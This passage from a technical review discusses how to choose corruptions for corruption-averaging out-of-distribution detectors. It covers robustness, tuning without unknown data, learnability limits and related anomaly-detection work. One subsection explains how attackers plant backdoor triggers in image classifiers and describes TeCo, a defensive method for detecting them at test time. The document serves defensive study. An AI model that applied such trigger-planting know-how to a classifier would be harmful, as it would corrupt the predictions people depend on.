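| MSP on CLIP | WaterBirds | other objects on water | 35.66 | 33.17 |
| ASH | ImageNet | NINCO | 69.22 | 68.59 |

CoVer did not worsen FPR95 in any of these tests, but it improved it by only 0.6 points in each of the two hardest. With MSP on CLIP, CoVer improved FPR95 by about 6 points on the four standard sets. The comparison is less clear for ASH, because CoVer's improvement on the standard sets was 12.5 points with ASH-B and 0.9 with ASH-S, and the paper doesn't specify which version was tested on NINCO.

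The noise-only version of Kalita and Singh's consistency score showed a similar pattern, beating MSP on far unknowns but not on near ones.

It isn't clear whether a different choice of corruption would improve detection of near unknowns. Zhang and colleagues give results on near sets only for the corruptions they had already selected, so the regret there can't be calculated. Some other corruption may work much better, or corruption may be of little use when known and unknown images share most of their features. Running the 90 single corruptions on NINCO would help distinguish these possibilities.

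### When the images are already degraded

Fog on a road obscures known and unknown objects alike. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports how existing detectors cope when every test image, known or unknown, carries one of the 15 main corruptions at severity 5. These are FPR95 values for four detectors built on CLIP, averaged over five unknown sets:

| Detector | Clean images | Degraded images |
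|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | 10.54 | 66.56 |
| LoCoOp | 10.73 | 58.02 |
| MSP on CLIP (MCM) | 14.40 | 63.08 |
| GL-MCM | 22.28 | 57.45 |

The best of the four on clean images became the worst on degraded ones, and the worst became the best. (The clean figure for MSP is far below the 42.73% in CoVer's tests, so results from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.)

Conventionally trained networks had the same problem. On a RegNet model, a detector called RMDS had the highest AUROC of the 19 existing methods on clean images, at 91.0%, but fell to 50.7% on degraded ones, which is about chance. ODIN scored only 81.9% on clean images but had the highest AUROC on degraded ones, at 80.0%. RMDS compares each image with stored statistics of the training images, and these no longer match once the image quality changes.

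None of these detectors averages over corrupted copies, so the experiment doesn't show how a configuration chosen on clean images would perform on degraded ones. In their CoVer experiments, Zhang and colleagues also scored only the corrupted copies, which amounts to running plain MSP on degraded images, since both the known and the unknown images were corrupted. FPR95 averaged about 82% over the 18 types at severity 5, compared with 43% on clean images. This suggests that with a poor camera, the "original" score in CoVer's average would already be unreliable. The detector would also add its own corruption to the existing damage, so a severity that was mild on clean validation images might be too strong.

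A developer who has only clean images will also set the threshold too high for degraded ones. If the scores are normally distributed and poor image quality lowers the score of every known image by one standard deviation, a threshold meant to accept 95% of known images will accept only about 74%.

Kalita and Singh tested directly whether a benefit found on one kind of corruption carries over to another. They used the 14 CIFAR-10 networks and all 19 corruptions, again to detect mistakes on known images. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an answer was correct, first from confidence measures alone and then with label stability and confidence changes added. The table shows how much the added measures improved AUROC on noisy images, depending on the data used to train this statistical model.

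| Training data | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other types of noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other families of corruption, but no noise | +0.002 |

Roughly half the gain remained when the model had been trained on related types of noise, and almost none remained otherwise. For two other corruption families, using the consistency measures without training on that family gave a lower AUROC than leaving the measures out, by 0.046 on blurred images and 0.012 on images with digital corruptions.

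These results are about classification errors, and the model learned to combine several measures, which CoVer doesn't do. Still, they suggest that validation images should have the kind of damage expected in use. If the camera often produces noisy pictures, the developer can add noise to both the known and the unknown validation images before comparing configurations.

### Another backbone or training recipe

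Zhang and colleagues ran CoVer on seven models that match images with text, apparently with the same corruptions for each. FPR95 fell in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and unknown set. It rose in the other two, both with the CLIP model that uses larger image patches (ViT-B/32), from 33.92% to 34.51% on iNaturalist and from 45.64% to 46.92% on Places. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On iNaturalist, it was 21 points with AltCLIP but only 2 with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

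The best corruption strength was also largely the same across the 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Kalita and Singh applied their six changes at five strengths and chose the best strength for each run on separate validation images. The mildest was best in 40 of 42 runs. But it was at the edge of the range, so the best strength might have varied more between networks if they had tested even milder ones. The consistency score remained below MSP at every strength.

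The best tuning data can also depend on the network. Mondal and colleagues found that ASH on ResNet-50 did better on four of five unknown sets when tuned on adversarial images than when tuned on noise images. On MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, tuning on noise images was better for all five. The differences were mostly around a point, so a wrong choice made little practical difference in this case.

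Even two networks with the same architecture can behave differently if they were trained differently. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, such as heavier image alteration or adversarial training. The type of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of model and detector explained 21%, more than either the model or the detector did by itself. When the researchers left out the near unknowns, on which all the detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

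Detectors such as ReAct and SCALE did very well on the standard ResNet-50, the model on which researchers usually develop and test such methods, but their results varied widely across training recipes. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to newer recipes changing the activation patterns that these detectors rely on. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard model, then declined slightly.

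Consistency scores are also sensitive to how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that consistency's AUROC was 0.081 below MSP's on networks with frozen ImageNet weights and a new final layer, but only 0.016 below on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The two groups of networks also differ in architecture and image size, so training may not explain the whole difference.

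None of the 21 detectors in the ResNet-50 study averages over corrupted copies, and CoVer's developers did not vary the training recipe while keeping the architecture fixed. There is good reason to expect the recipe to matter, because some recipes train on noisy or otherwise altered images. A network trained this way should stay more confident when the detector corrupts a known image, which would help CoVer, but it may also stay more confident on corrupted unknown images, which would hurt. Which effect is larger probably depends on the corruption, so a developer who retrains the network should choose the configuration again, even if the architecture and known classes stay the same.

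## Can the choice be made without examples of unknown inputs?

A developer often has no images that resemble the unknown inputs the detector will meet. Researchers have instead used known classes held out of training, artificial images or features, or known images alone. Each substitute relies on an assumption about the unknown inputs. Most of the evidence on how well these substitutes work is indirect, because it comes from tuning other settings of other detectors rather than from choosing a corruption.

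### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose a classifier knows only cats and dogs, and the developer must choose between blurring the image and removing its colour. The unknown images might be carpets, whose texture the model mistakes for fur, or smooth ginger cushions, whose colour it mistakes for a cat's. These invented numbers give the model's confidence:

| | Cats and dogs | Carpets | Cushions |
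|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blurred copy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Colourless copy | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average with the blurred copy | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average with the colourless copy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average with both copies | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Blurring separates the known images from the carpets but not from the cushions, and removing colour does the opposite. The known images average 0.55 under both corruptions, so no amount of known data can show which one to use. A rule based only on known images gives the same corruption whether the unknown images are carpets or cushions, and that corruption fails to separate one of the two kinds from the known images.

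Averaging in both copies would solve this particular problem, since a threshold of 0.5 then rejects both carpets and cushions. But it works only because we assumed that no other kinds of unknown input would appear. An unknown image that kept its confidence of 0.60 under both corruptions would still pass.

CoVer's results with CLIP contain a real pair of this kind. In the single-corruption tests by Zhang and colleagues, JPEG compression had the opposite effect to speckle noise on two of the unknown sets:

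| Corruption (severity) | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on SUN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.95 | 37.57 |
| Speckle noise (5) | 19.30 | 44.35 |
| JPEG compression (3) | 38.71 | 34.75 |

### The impossibility results

Fang, Li and colleagues studied the limit in general terms in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their learner must produce a detector from examples of the known distribution alone. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its family of detectors allows as the number of examples grows.

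They proved that detection is not learnable if those pairs include all possible distributions, except for trivial families of detectors. The difficulty comes from overlap, that is, from inputs that either distribution could produce. If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is unknown, a detector $h$ has the error

$$R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its errors on known and unknown inputs. For a fixed detector this is a straight line in $\alpha$. Now take the extreme case in which known and unknown inputs look exactly alike. Accepting everything gives an error of $\alpha$ and rejecting everything gives $1-\alpha$, so the better policy changes at $\alpha=0.5$. The training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the learner can't know which policy to adopt.

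Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both distributions. The result holds for families of detectors that have limited flexibility, can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. For neural networks, learnability in this setting requires a finite number of possible inputs. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because there are about $10^{7398}$ different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

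Two years later, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC. AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, so knowing how common unknown inputs will be would not remove the problem.

The 2022 paper also has a positive result directly relevant to corruptions. If the known distribution is one of finitely many and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each known distribution, a single detector must come as close as we like to the lowest error on known inputs and, for every possible unknown distribution, to the lowest error on unknown inputs. In the invented example, blurring alone fails this condition because of the cushions, and removing colour alone fails it because of the carpets. Using both copies satisfies it, but only if every unknown input is a carpet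 or a cushion.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked whether a weaker goal is achievable. They let the number of examples needed vary without limit from one distribution to another, and they put no restriction on the family of detectors. Detection is still not always learnable when the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs never coincide. It becomes learnable if one assumes a little more:

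| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? | With a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known and unknown inputs lie more than a distance $\tau$ apart | yes | if the known region has a bounded size |
| The known or the unknown distribution has a smooth density | yes | if the known region has a bounded size |
| The known region is convex, with a continuous distribution | yes | no |

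Their learning procedure considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the known examples, and accepts an input only if none of the corresponding unknown distributions could produce it. Under the distance assumption, this means accepting inputs within $\tau$ of a known example. The developer has to supply $\tau$, and any value is an assumption about the unknown inputs.

These are worst-case results about learning a detector, and picking one of 90 corruptions for an existing detector is a much smaller task. They rule out a guarantee, but a selection rule may still do well on the unknown inputs that occur in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that far unknowns are learnable with a suitable family of detectors, while near unknowns may not be. The usefulness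 of a proposed rule therefore depends on what it assumes and how often the assumption is true.

### Holding out known classes

One way to get unknown images is to pretend that some known classes are unknown. Mondal and colleagues, whose comparison of tuning sets appeared in the previous section, developed this into a full procedure:

1. Choose $M$ known classes at random and remove them from the training data.
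2. Train a new copy of the network on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat with other random choices, to get $N$ networks.
4. For each network, draw $J$ tuning sets that mix images of its remaining classes with images of its held-out ones.
5. Find the detector settings with the best average result over all the networks and tuning sets.
6. Do the same for other values of $M$, compare the winners on freshly drawn tuning sets, and keep one.
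7. Use its settings with the original network, which knows all the classes.

With AUROC as the measure, step 5 looks for the settings $\phi$ that maximize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\text{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi)$$

Averaging over networks matters because a single random choice of classes could be unusually easy or hard. Mondal and colleagues search with Bayesian optimization, using the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

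The main drawback is retraining. Their experiments require 50 networks for CIFAR-10 (five values of $M$, ten random choices each), 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet architecture. They report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, which can hardly include training 30 ImageNet networks from scratch. They acknowledge that the method would need a lot of computation for large language models and for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

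The procedure assumes that settings that work on held-out classes also work on real unknowns. Held-out classes come from the same photo collection as the known ones, so they are near unknowns. Mondal and colleagues argue that such hard examples should teach the detector to recognize far unknowns too. Their comparison with OpenOOD's tuning set of real unknown images only partly supports this. These are average AUROC values for ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known set:

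| Detector | Near, tuned on real unknowns | Near, tuned on held-out classes | Far, tuned on real unknowns | Far, tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38 | 77.44 | 93.67 | 92.64 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 78.22 | 95.74 | 95.26 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 71.48 | 90.18 | 89.93 |
| VRA | 77.75 | 75.29 | 94.89 | 91.85 |
| PLF | 76.82 | 78.08 | 95.27 | 91.90 |

PLF reshapes a network's activations with a function made of straight segments, and has seven settings. On near unknowns, tuning with held-out classes gave slightly better results than tuning with real unknown images for four of the five detectors. On far unknowns, it gave worse results for all five, by up to 3.4 points. The comparison somewhat favors real unknown images, because OpenOOD's tuning images come from the same collection as one of the far test sets. Even so, tuning without unknown images reduced performance only a little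 here for the three detectors with a single setting.

The number of classes to hold out, $M$, is hard to choose well. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the procedure selected ten held-out classes for ASH, KNN and PLF, but thirty would have given each method an average test AUROC about 0.9 points higher. Comparing values of $M$ by their tuning results is questionable in principle because each value creates a different test. A high AUROC may reflect good settings or just held-out classes that were easy to detect.

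None of the five detectors corrupts its input, so we can't tell from these results whether held-out classes would help in choosing a good corruption. This would be easy to test with CLIP, because a developer can hold out a class by deleting its name from the list, without retraining. The developer would run the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and their 90 corrupted versions through the image encoder once and store their similarities to the class names. Removing 50 of the 1,000 names would then let 2,500 of the original images serve as unknown inputs, and each new random choice of names would need only a new softmax over the remaining ones.

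Testing on held-out classes might not show clearly which corruptions work better. CoVer made little difference when Zhang and colleagues split ImageNet into small known and unknown subsets. If the differences between corruptions on held-out classes are just as small, their ranking could easily be due to chance. ImageNet also contains many dog breeds, so holding out one terrier breed while keeping others may measure how well the detector distinguishes breeds more than how well it detects unfamiliar objects.

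### Noise and adversarial images

Artificial images avoid the retraining. To make a noise image, Mondal and colleagues draw every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and clip the result to the valid range of 0 to 255. To make an adversarial image, they start from a known photograph $x$ with label $y$ and move each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error $\mathcal{L}$:

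$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\bigr)$$

They then tune the detector to separate ordinary known images from these artificial ones.

Both methods still require the developer to choose a severity, in this case for the pretend unknowns. Mondal and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128, and adversarial changes with $\epsilon$ at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They found that the noise level made a significant difference, and remarked that earlier papers don't discuss how to set it.

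They solve this by tuning the detector at each strength, generating fresh artificial images and comparing the results. This resembles their method for choosing $M$ and has the same weakness. If they pick the strength with the highest AUROC, the comparison favours whichever artificial images are easiest to detect, and those may be the least useful for tuning.

Artificial images can mislead badly. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with MNIST (handwritten digits) as the unknown set.

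| Detector | Settings | Noise images | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 66.34 | 72.96 | 77.28 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.71 | 83.07 | 73.81 |
| KNN | 1 | 83.00 | 83.00 | 82.64 |
| VRA | 3 | 57.16 | 73.30 | 76.89 |
| PLF | 7 | 51.75 | 76.61 | 78.71 |

When PLF was tuned on noise images, it did barely better than guessing. Tuning it on held-out classes instead raised its AUROC by 27 points, but for ASH, held-out classes were the worst of the three choices. Noise images and MNIST digits both look very different from CIFAR-100 photographs, but that evidently doesn't make them similar enough for noise to stand in for digits.

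In the CIFAR tests, held-out classes gave the best result in 10 of 12 cases for VRA and 10 of 12 for PLF. The ImageNet results are less clear. Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes were best for PLF on all five unknown sets with ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three. On Textures, noise images gave PLF an AUROC of 95.4%, while held-out classes gave 90.3%.

Using such images to choose a corruption would probably cause further problems, although these experiments don't test this. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it turns random noise nearly plain grey. The model's confidence might change sharply, but for reasons that have little to do with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Adversarial images still show known objects, so if a blur removes the tiny changes that make them adversarial, the copy becomes an ordinary picture of a known class and may score as one.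 The blur would then rank lower in the search, even if it helps with real unknown images.

### Making unknown features from known ones

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, create artificial unknowns inside the network. (They are a different team from the one behind ODIN.) Their detector, LogitGap, measures how far the largest logit stands above the next few. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_1,z_2,\dots$, the score is

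$$S_N(x)=z_1-\bar z_N,\qquad \bar z_N=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}z_j$$

Someone has to choose $N$, the number of logits to include. A small $N$ discards information, and a large one adds logits for irrelevant classes, which are mostly noise. The aim is to make the average score of known inputs exceed that of unknown inputs by as much as possible. Since $z_1$ doesn't depend on $N$, this means choosing the $N$ that maximizes

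$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}[\bar z_N]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\bar z_N]$$

Liang, Hou and colleagues estimate the first term without unknown images by taking at most 100 known images, interpolating between their features and adding random noise. They assume that points between known examples in the feature space behave like real unknowns, at least in their smaller logits. This assumption is less demanding than it may seem, because they have only one whole number to choose.

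The method doesn't carry over directly to corruptions, because an interpolated feature has no corresponding image to blur. A developer could blend two photographs pixel by pixel, but a mixture of a dog and a lorry is not much like a new object or an interpolated feature.

A developer using artificial unknowns for CoVer should also compare corruptions by AUROC or FPR95 instead of by the gap between average scores. In the earlier numerical example, the gentle corruption lowered FPR95 even though it narrowed this gap, so choosing the corruption with the widest gap would have ruled it out.

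### Using known images alone

The most economical approach makes no artificial unknowns at all. Hsu, Shen, Jin and Kira took it in *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a revision of the ODIN detector. ODIN's developers had used unknown images to choose $\varepsilon$, the size of its pixel shift. Hsu and colleagues instead choose the value that gives the highest total score on known validation images:

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\underset{\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\sum_{x\in V_k}S(\tilde x_{\varepsilon})$$

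where $\tilde x_{\varepsilon}$ is the shifted image. The assumption is that whatever raises confidence most on known images will raise it less on unknown ones. (Mondal and colleagues describe noise images as the only earlier attempt they know of to tune detectors without a chosen tuning set, which overlooks this work.)

The same rule would be useless for CoVer. Corruptions normally lower the model's confidence on known images, so the mildest corruption on the list, or no corruption at all, gets the highest total score. In the worked example at the start, the rule would have rejected the mild corruption that put the two images in the right order.

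A more promising use of known images is to limit how much corruption reduces the classifier's accuracy. The developer corrupts labelled known images, measures accuracy at each severity, and rules out any corruption that lowers it by more than, say, five percentage points. A copy in which the classifier can no longer recognize known objects is unlikely to help separate them from unknown ones. Such a cap would also put all corruption types on a common scale, which the severity numbers do not.

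Zhang and colleagues' results allow only a rough check, because their detection tables don't include accuracy on corrupted images. We can still see what happens if the developer rules out high severities. The table summarizes their single-corruption tests, in which the FPR95 without corruption was 42.73%.

| Severities allowed | Corruptions | Number that helped | Best FPR95 | Mean FPR95 | Worst FPR95 |
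|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 38.1 | 41.7 | 45.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 36 | 25 | 37.6 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 54 | 35 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 45.7 |
| 1 to 5 | 90 | 50 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 55.3 |

If the developer stops at severity 2, the largest possible loss falls from 12.6 points to 2.8, and the chance that a randomly chosen corruption helps rises from 56% to 69%. The best possible result also falls by 2.2 points, and the mean hardly changes. This seems a good tradeoff for a developer with no unknown images, although the figures come from one model.

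An accuracy cap would differ from a severity cap in that it might allow strong brightness changes but exclude mild elastic transforms, for example. It might also exclude contrast at severity 4, the best corruption in the table. Copies that do badly alone can still help in the average, as strong contrast did, so the cap shouldn't be too strict.

A cap also can't rank the corruptions that pass. In the example with carpets and cushions, blurring and removing colour lowered confidence on the known images by exactly the same amount. Choosing between them still requires a reason to expect one kind of unknown image more than the other.

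### The same debate in anomaly detection

Researchers in anomaly detection have argued about this problem for some years. They usually try to find defective or unusual items after training a detector only on normal examples. In the self-supervised version, they alter normal images, for example by rotating them or cutting out a patch, and use the altered copies as pretend anomalies during training.

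Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argued in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that results depend largely on the choice of alteration and that many papers make this choice unfairly. They cite studies that selected different artificial anomalies for different test sets, which requires knowing in advance what the real anomalies will be. In their view, this practice exaggerates the field's progress, and the lack of labelled anomalies does not excuse it.

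They tested three detectors on 420 tasks. In 360 of these, one class of images was normal and another was the anomaly. In the other 60, they created the anomalies themselves by cutting out patches, flipping images or inverting colours, so they knew exactly what the detector had to find. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for one detector, a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore altered images.

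| Alteration in training | Cut-out anomalies | Flipped anomalies | Inverted anomalies | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out a patch | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| Flipping | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| Inverting colours | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 | 0.690 |
| Several geometric changes | 0.813 | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.621 |

Each alteration works best on anomalies of its own kind. This detector flags an image if its attempted restoration differs a lot from the input. For example, a network trained to undo flips leaves normal images alone but flips an upside-down one back, which produces a large difference. In one test, the normal images were sixes and the anomalies were nines. Training with rotations raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.903, presumably because a rotated six looks like a nine.

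The corruption's strength also had to match. The cut-out anomalies had patches averaging 19% of the image's width. Training with patches of up to 40% improved detection over an ordinary autoencoder, while patches of 60% or more made it worse.

Real anomalies rarely match a single alteration this closely. When the anomalies were other classes of object, flipping worked best of the four alterations for one detector, inverting colours for another, and the set of geometric changes for the third. An alteration that improved detection on average could also make it worse for some classes. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training on rotated aeroplanes made one detector better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and lorries, which it had previously detected easily.

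For a detector like CoVer, these experiments are more useful as a guide to how to choose corruptions than to which ones to choose. Their altered images stand in for anomalies during training, so they should resemble anomalies, but CoVer's corrupted copies don't have to. In both settings, the best alteration depends on the inputs the detector will receive.

### Selecting with unlabelled data

After that study, researchers in anomaly detection began looking for ways to choose the alteration without labels. In *DSV*, Yoo et al. propose a validation loss that estimates how well an alteration matches the anomalies, based on how the test data are arranged. This loss outperformed a wide range of other selection methods on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a loss that compares altered training images with unlabelled validation images, and uses it to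 tune settings such as the amount of blurring or masking. On 41 tasks, the method beat detectors whose settings researchers had chosen by manual search without labels.

The idea has spread to other kinds of data. Deforce, Lee and colleagues, in *TSA on AutoPilot*, apply self-tuning to time series, where an anomaly may be a spike or a change of trend. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, criticize recent studies of anomaly detection in networks of connected items for using labels to choose settings. They propose an internal measure of quality instead, which they tested with ten detection algorithms.

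The two image methods need anomalies but not labels. The self-tuning method uses the anomalies in the unlabelled validation images, so a developer with only normal images couldn't use it. It suits someone whose system is already running and collecting a mixture of known and unknown inputs.

Such a developer could choose a corruption for CoVer with an even simpler calculation. For each configuration, set the threshold to accept 95% of known validation images, then count how many of the unlabelled images pass. If a share $\pi$ of these is unknown, and the rest resemble the known validation images, the expected result is

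$$\text{share accepted}=0.95\,(1-\pi)+\pi\cdot\text{FPR95}$$

The share $\pi$ is the same for every configuration, so the configuration that accepts the fewest unlabelled images also has the lowest FPR95. The developer doesn't need to know $\pi$ or label any images.

The method works well only if unknown images are fairly common. Suppose they make up 20% of the collection, and two configurations have an FPR95 of 43% and 35%. They will accept 84.6% and 83.0% of the unlabelled images, a difference large enough to detect with 10,000 images. If only 1% of the images are unknown, the difference shrinks to 0.08 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

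A bigger risk is that the known images may have changed. If the camera has become dirty since the developer collected the validation set, confidence will also fall on known images, and the configuration that accepts the fewest inputs may be the one that rejects the most known images taken with the dirty camera. Checking a few hundred rejected images by eye would reveal the problem and give the developer some labelled examples of unknown inputs to use for ordinary validation.

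## Can a detector avoid choosing?

Some detectors use a rule instead of a fixed configuration. They use every corruption, select copies separately for each image, combine corruptions that fail on different images, or learn a weight for each copy. Most of these designs come from related tasks, such as detecting tampered or AI-generated images, so their results are only indirect evidence about unknown inputs.

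### Using every corruption

A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants in a classifier by tampering with its training images. The model behaves normally unless an image contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner, in which case it predicts the class the attacker wants. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which uses all 15 main corruption types to look for triggers.

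For each type $k$, TeCo raises the severity from 1 to 5 and records the first severity $L_k$ at which the predicted class changes. If the class never changes, $L_k$ is 6. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers over the $K$ types:

$$\text{TeCo}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-\bar L)^2}$$

A high score means the prediction survives some corruptions much better than others, which suggests a trigger. For example, with five corruption types, a clean image that changes class at severities 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3 would score 0.49. An image with a trigger might change class at 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6, and would score 2.45. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that a backdoored model relies on the trigger as a shortcut, and that a simple pattern can survive some corruptions and disappear under others.

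TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 over seven kinds of attack, five datasets and four network designs. It needs only the predicted classes, not the confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues also tried smaller sets of corruptions:

| Corruptions used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.780 |
| Blur only | 0.661 |
| Weather only | 0.637 |
| Digital only | 0.536 |
| Noise and blur | 0.906 |
| All except noise | 0.771 |
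| All except digital | 0.938 |
| All 15 | 0.945 |

TeCo worked best when it used every corruption type, as did the classifier that Techapanurak and colleagues trained on corrupted images. But TeCo depends heavily on the three noise types. Noise plus any one other group scored at least 0.90, while the twelve other types together did slightly worse than noise alone. TeCo's users therefore don't have to choose among the corruption types, but they still need the set to include the right ones.

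Other kinds of data require someone to choose a new set of corruptions. *STEP* (2026) tested TeCo on voice recognition, where its AUROC fell to 4.77% on one attack. An AUROC that far below 50% means the score usually ranks clean and triggered inputs in the wrong order. *STEP* attributes this to the corruptions disrupting normal speech more than they disrupted the triggers. TeCo also did poorly on object detection in photographs. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), its AUROC averaged only 58% over seven attacks on one model.

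The threshold also has to be chosen. Liu, Li and colleagues say that TeCo needs no extra data because one can set the threshold to 1. This gave an average accuracy of about 79%, but for convolutional networks accuracy ranged from 65% on one dataset to 92% on another. Using 50 clean images to set the threshold raised the average to about 90%.

They did not test TeCo on unknown classes. An image from an unknown class might also give an uneven pattern if the model's confidence comes from a texture that blurring removes but brightening doesn't. However, an ordinary classifier has no planted shortcut to make the pattern so extreme. On one model without a backdoor, a threshold set for backdoored models flagged about 55% of clean images.

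### Selecting copies for each image

OT-Detector, from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *OT-DETECTOR*, selects views of each image by confidence. Its views are random crops, not corruptions. The detector works with CLIP in these steps:

1. Cut 256 random crops from the image.
2. Discard any crop whose predicted class differs from that of the whole image.
3. Rank the rest by margin, the gap between the two highest class similarities, and keep the top 20.
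4. Add up the features of those crops, weighted by margin.
5. Score the result using optimal transport, which matches a batch of images to the class names at the lowest total cost.

The transport step gives two scores, one for how strongly the image matches its best class and one for how cheaply it matches the classes overall. This table shows FPR95 averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, with ImageNet as the known set:

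| Score | Whole image | Selected crops |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 42.74 | 38.67 |
| Transport, best match | 31.30 | 27.88 |
| Transport, total cost | 43.76 | 29.25 |
| Both transport scores | 29.54 | 23.65 |

With MSP, selecting crops lowered FPR95 by about 4 points. CoVer, using twelve fixed corruptions, reached an FPR95 of 36.62% on the same model and unknown sets. Per-image selection did slightly worse in this comparison and took about twenty times as many passes. Much of OT-Detector's advantage comes from the transport scores.

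Selecting crops by confidence could favour the images a detector should reject. An unknown image may have twenty crops out of 256 that resemble a known class. Suppose the margins of a known image's crops average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while those of an unknown image average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the top 20 of 256 average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The selected crops then average 0.69 for the known image and 0.73 for the unknown one, so selection has reversed the order. Step 2 doesn't help, because for an unknown image it keeps the crops that repeat the original mistake.

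Experiments by Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that this doesn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit. Keeping the crops with the largest margins gave an FPR95 of 23.65%, compared with 28.51% for keeping those with the smallest. In a harder test with related ImageNet classes, keeping only crops that agreed with the original prediction lowered FPR95 from 24.42% to 22.60%.

They show how selecting crops can help even when CLIP is overconfident about an image from an unknown class. CLIP mistook one bird for a jay, and the selected crops concentrated on its tail, the part most like a jay's. A tail alone matches the name "jay" less well than a whole jay does, so the combined features moved away from the known class.

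But these experiments average over all the unknown images without isolating the overconfident ones. In one discouraging result, with the ten classes of ImageNet-10 as known and ImageNet-100 as unknown, OT-Detector did worse than plain MSP, with an FPR95 of 3.06% compared with 2.29%. Liu, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of class names, which gives the selection little information to use. A varied set of unknown images may also contain more crops that resemble a known class by chance. Comparing scores before and after selection, only for unknown images that start with high confidence, would test this directly.

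OT-Detector also has at least four settings: the number of crops, the number to keep, the smoothness of the transport solution and the weight between the two transport scores. Liu, Tang and colleagues chose the weight separately for each unknown test set. Based on their published results, the best single weight for all four sets would give an average FPR95 of 24.75% instead of 23.65%, which is still less than a percentage point below the 25.40% they report for NegLabel.

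### Combining noise and blur

Detectors of AI-generated images show more clearly how corruptions can have opposite weaknesses. *RIGID* (2024), by He, Chen and Ho, describes a detector that adds faint noise to an image and measures how far the image's features move in a pretrained network. The method relies on the assumption that the features of real photographs move less than those of generated images.

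Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, found that noise works well on general images but poorly on some generated faces, while blur does the reverse. Their detector, MINDER, measures how far each change moves an image's features and uses the smaller distance, so it flags an image only if both distances are large. They reason that a real image should withstand at least one of the two changes. They also improved the blur with a method they call contrastive blur, which compares a blurred copy of the image with a sharpened one.

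| Distance used | AUROC, faces | AUROC, general images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 72.9 | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Blur | 86.7 | 53.9 | 70.3 |
| Larger of the two | 78.7 | 66.6 | 72.7 |
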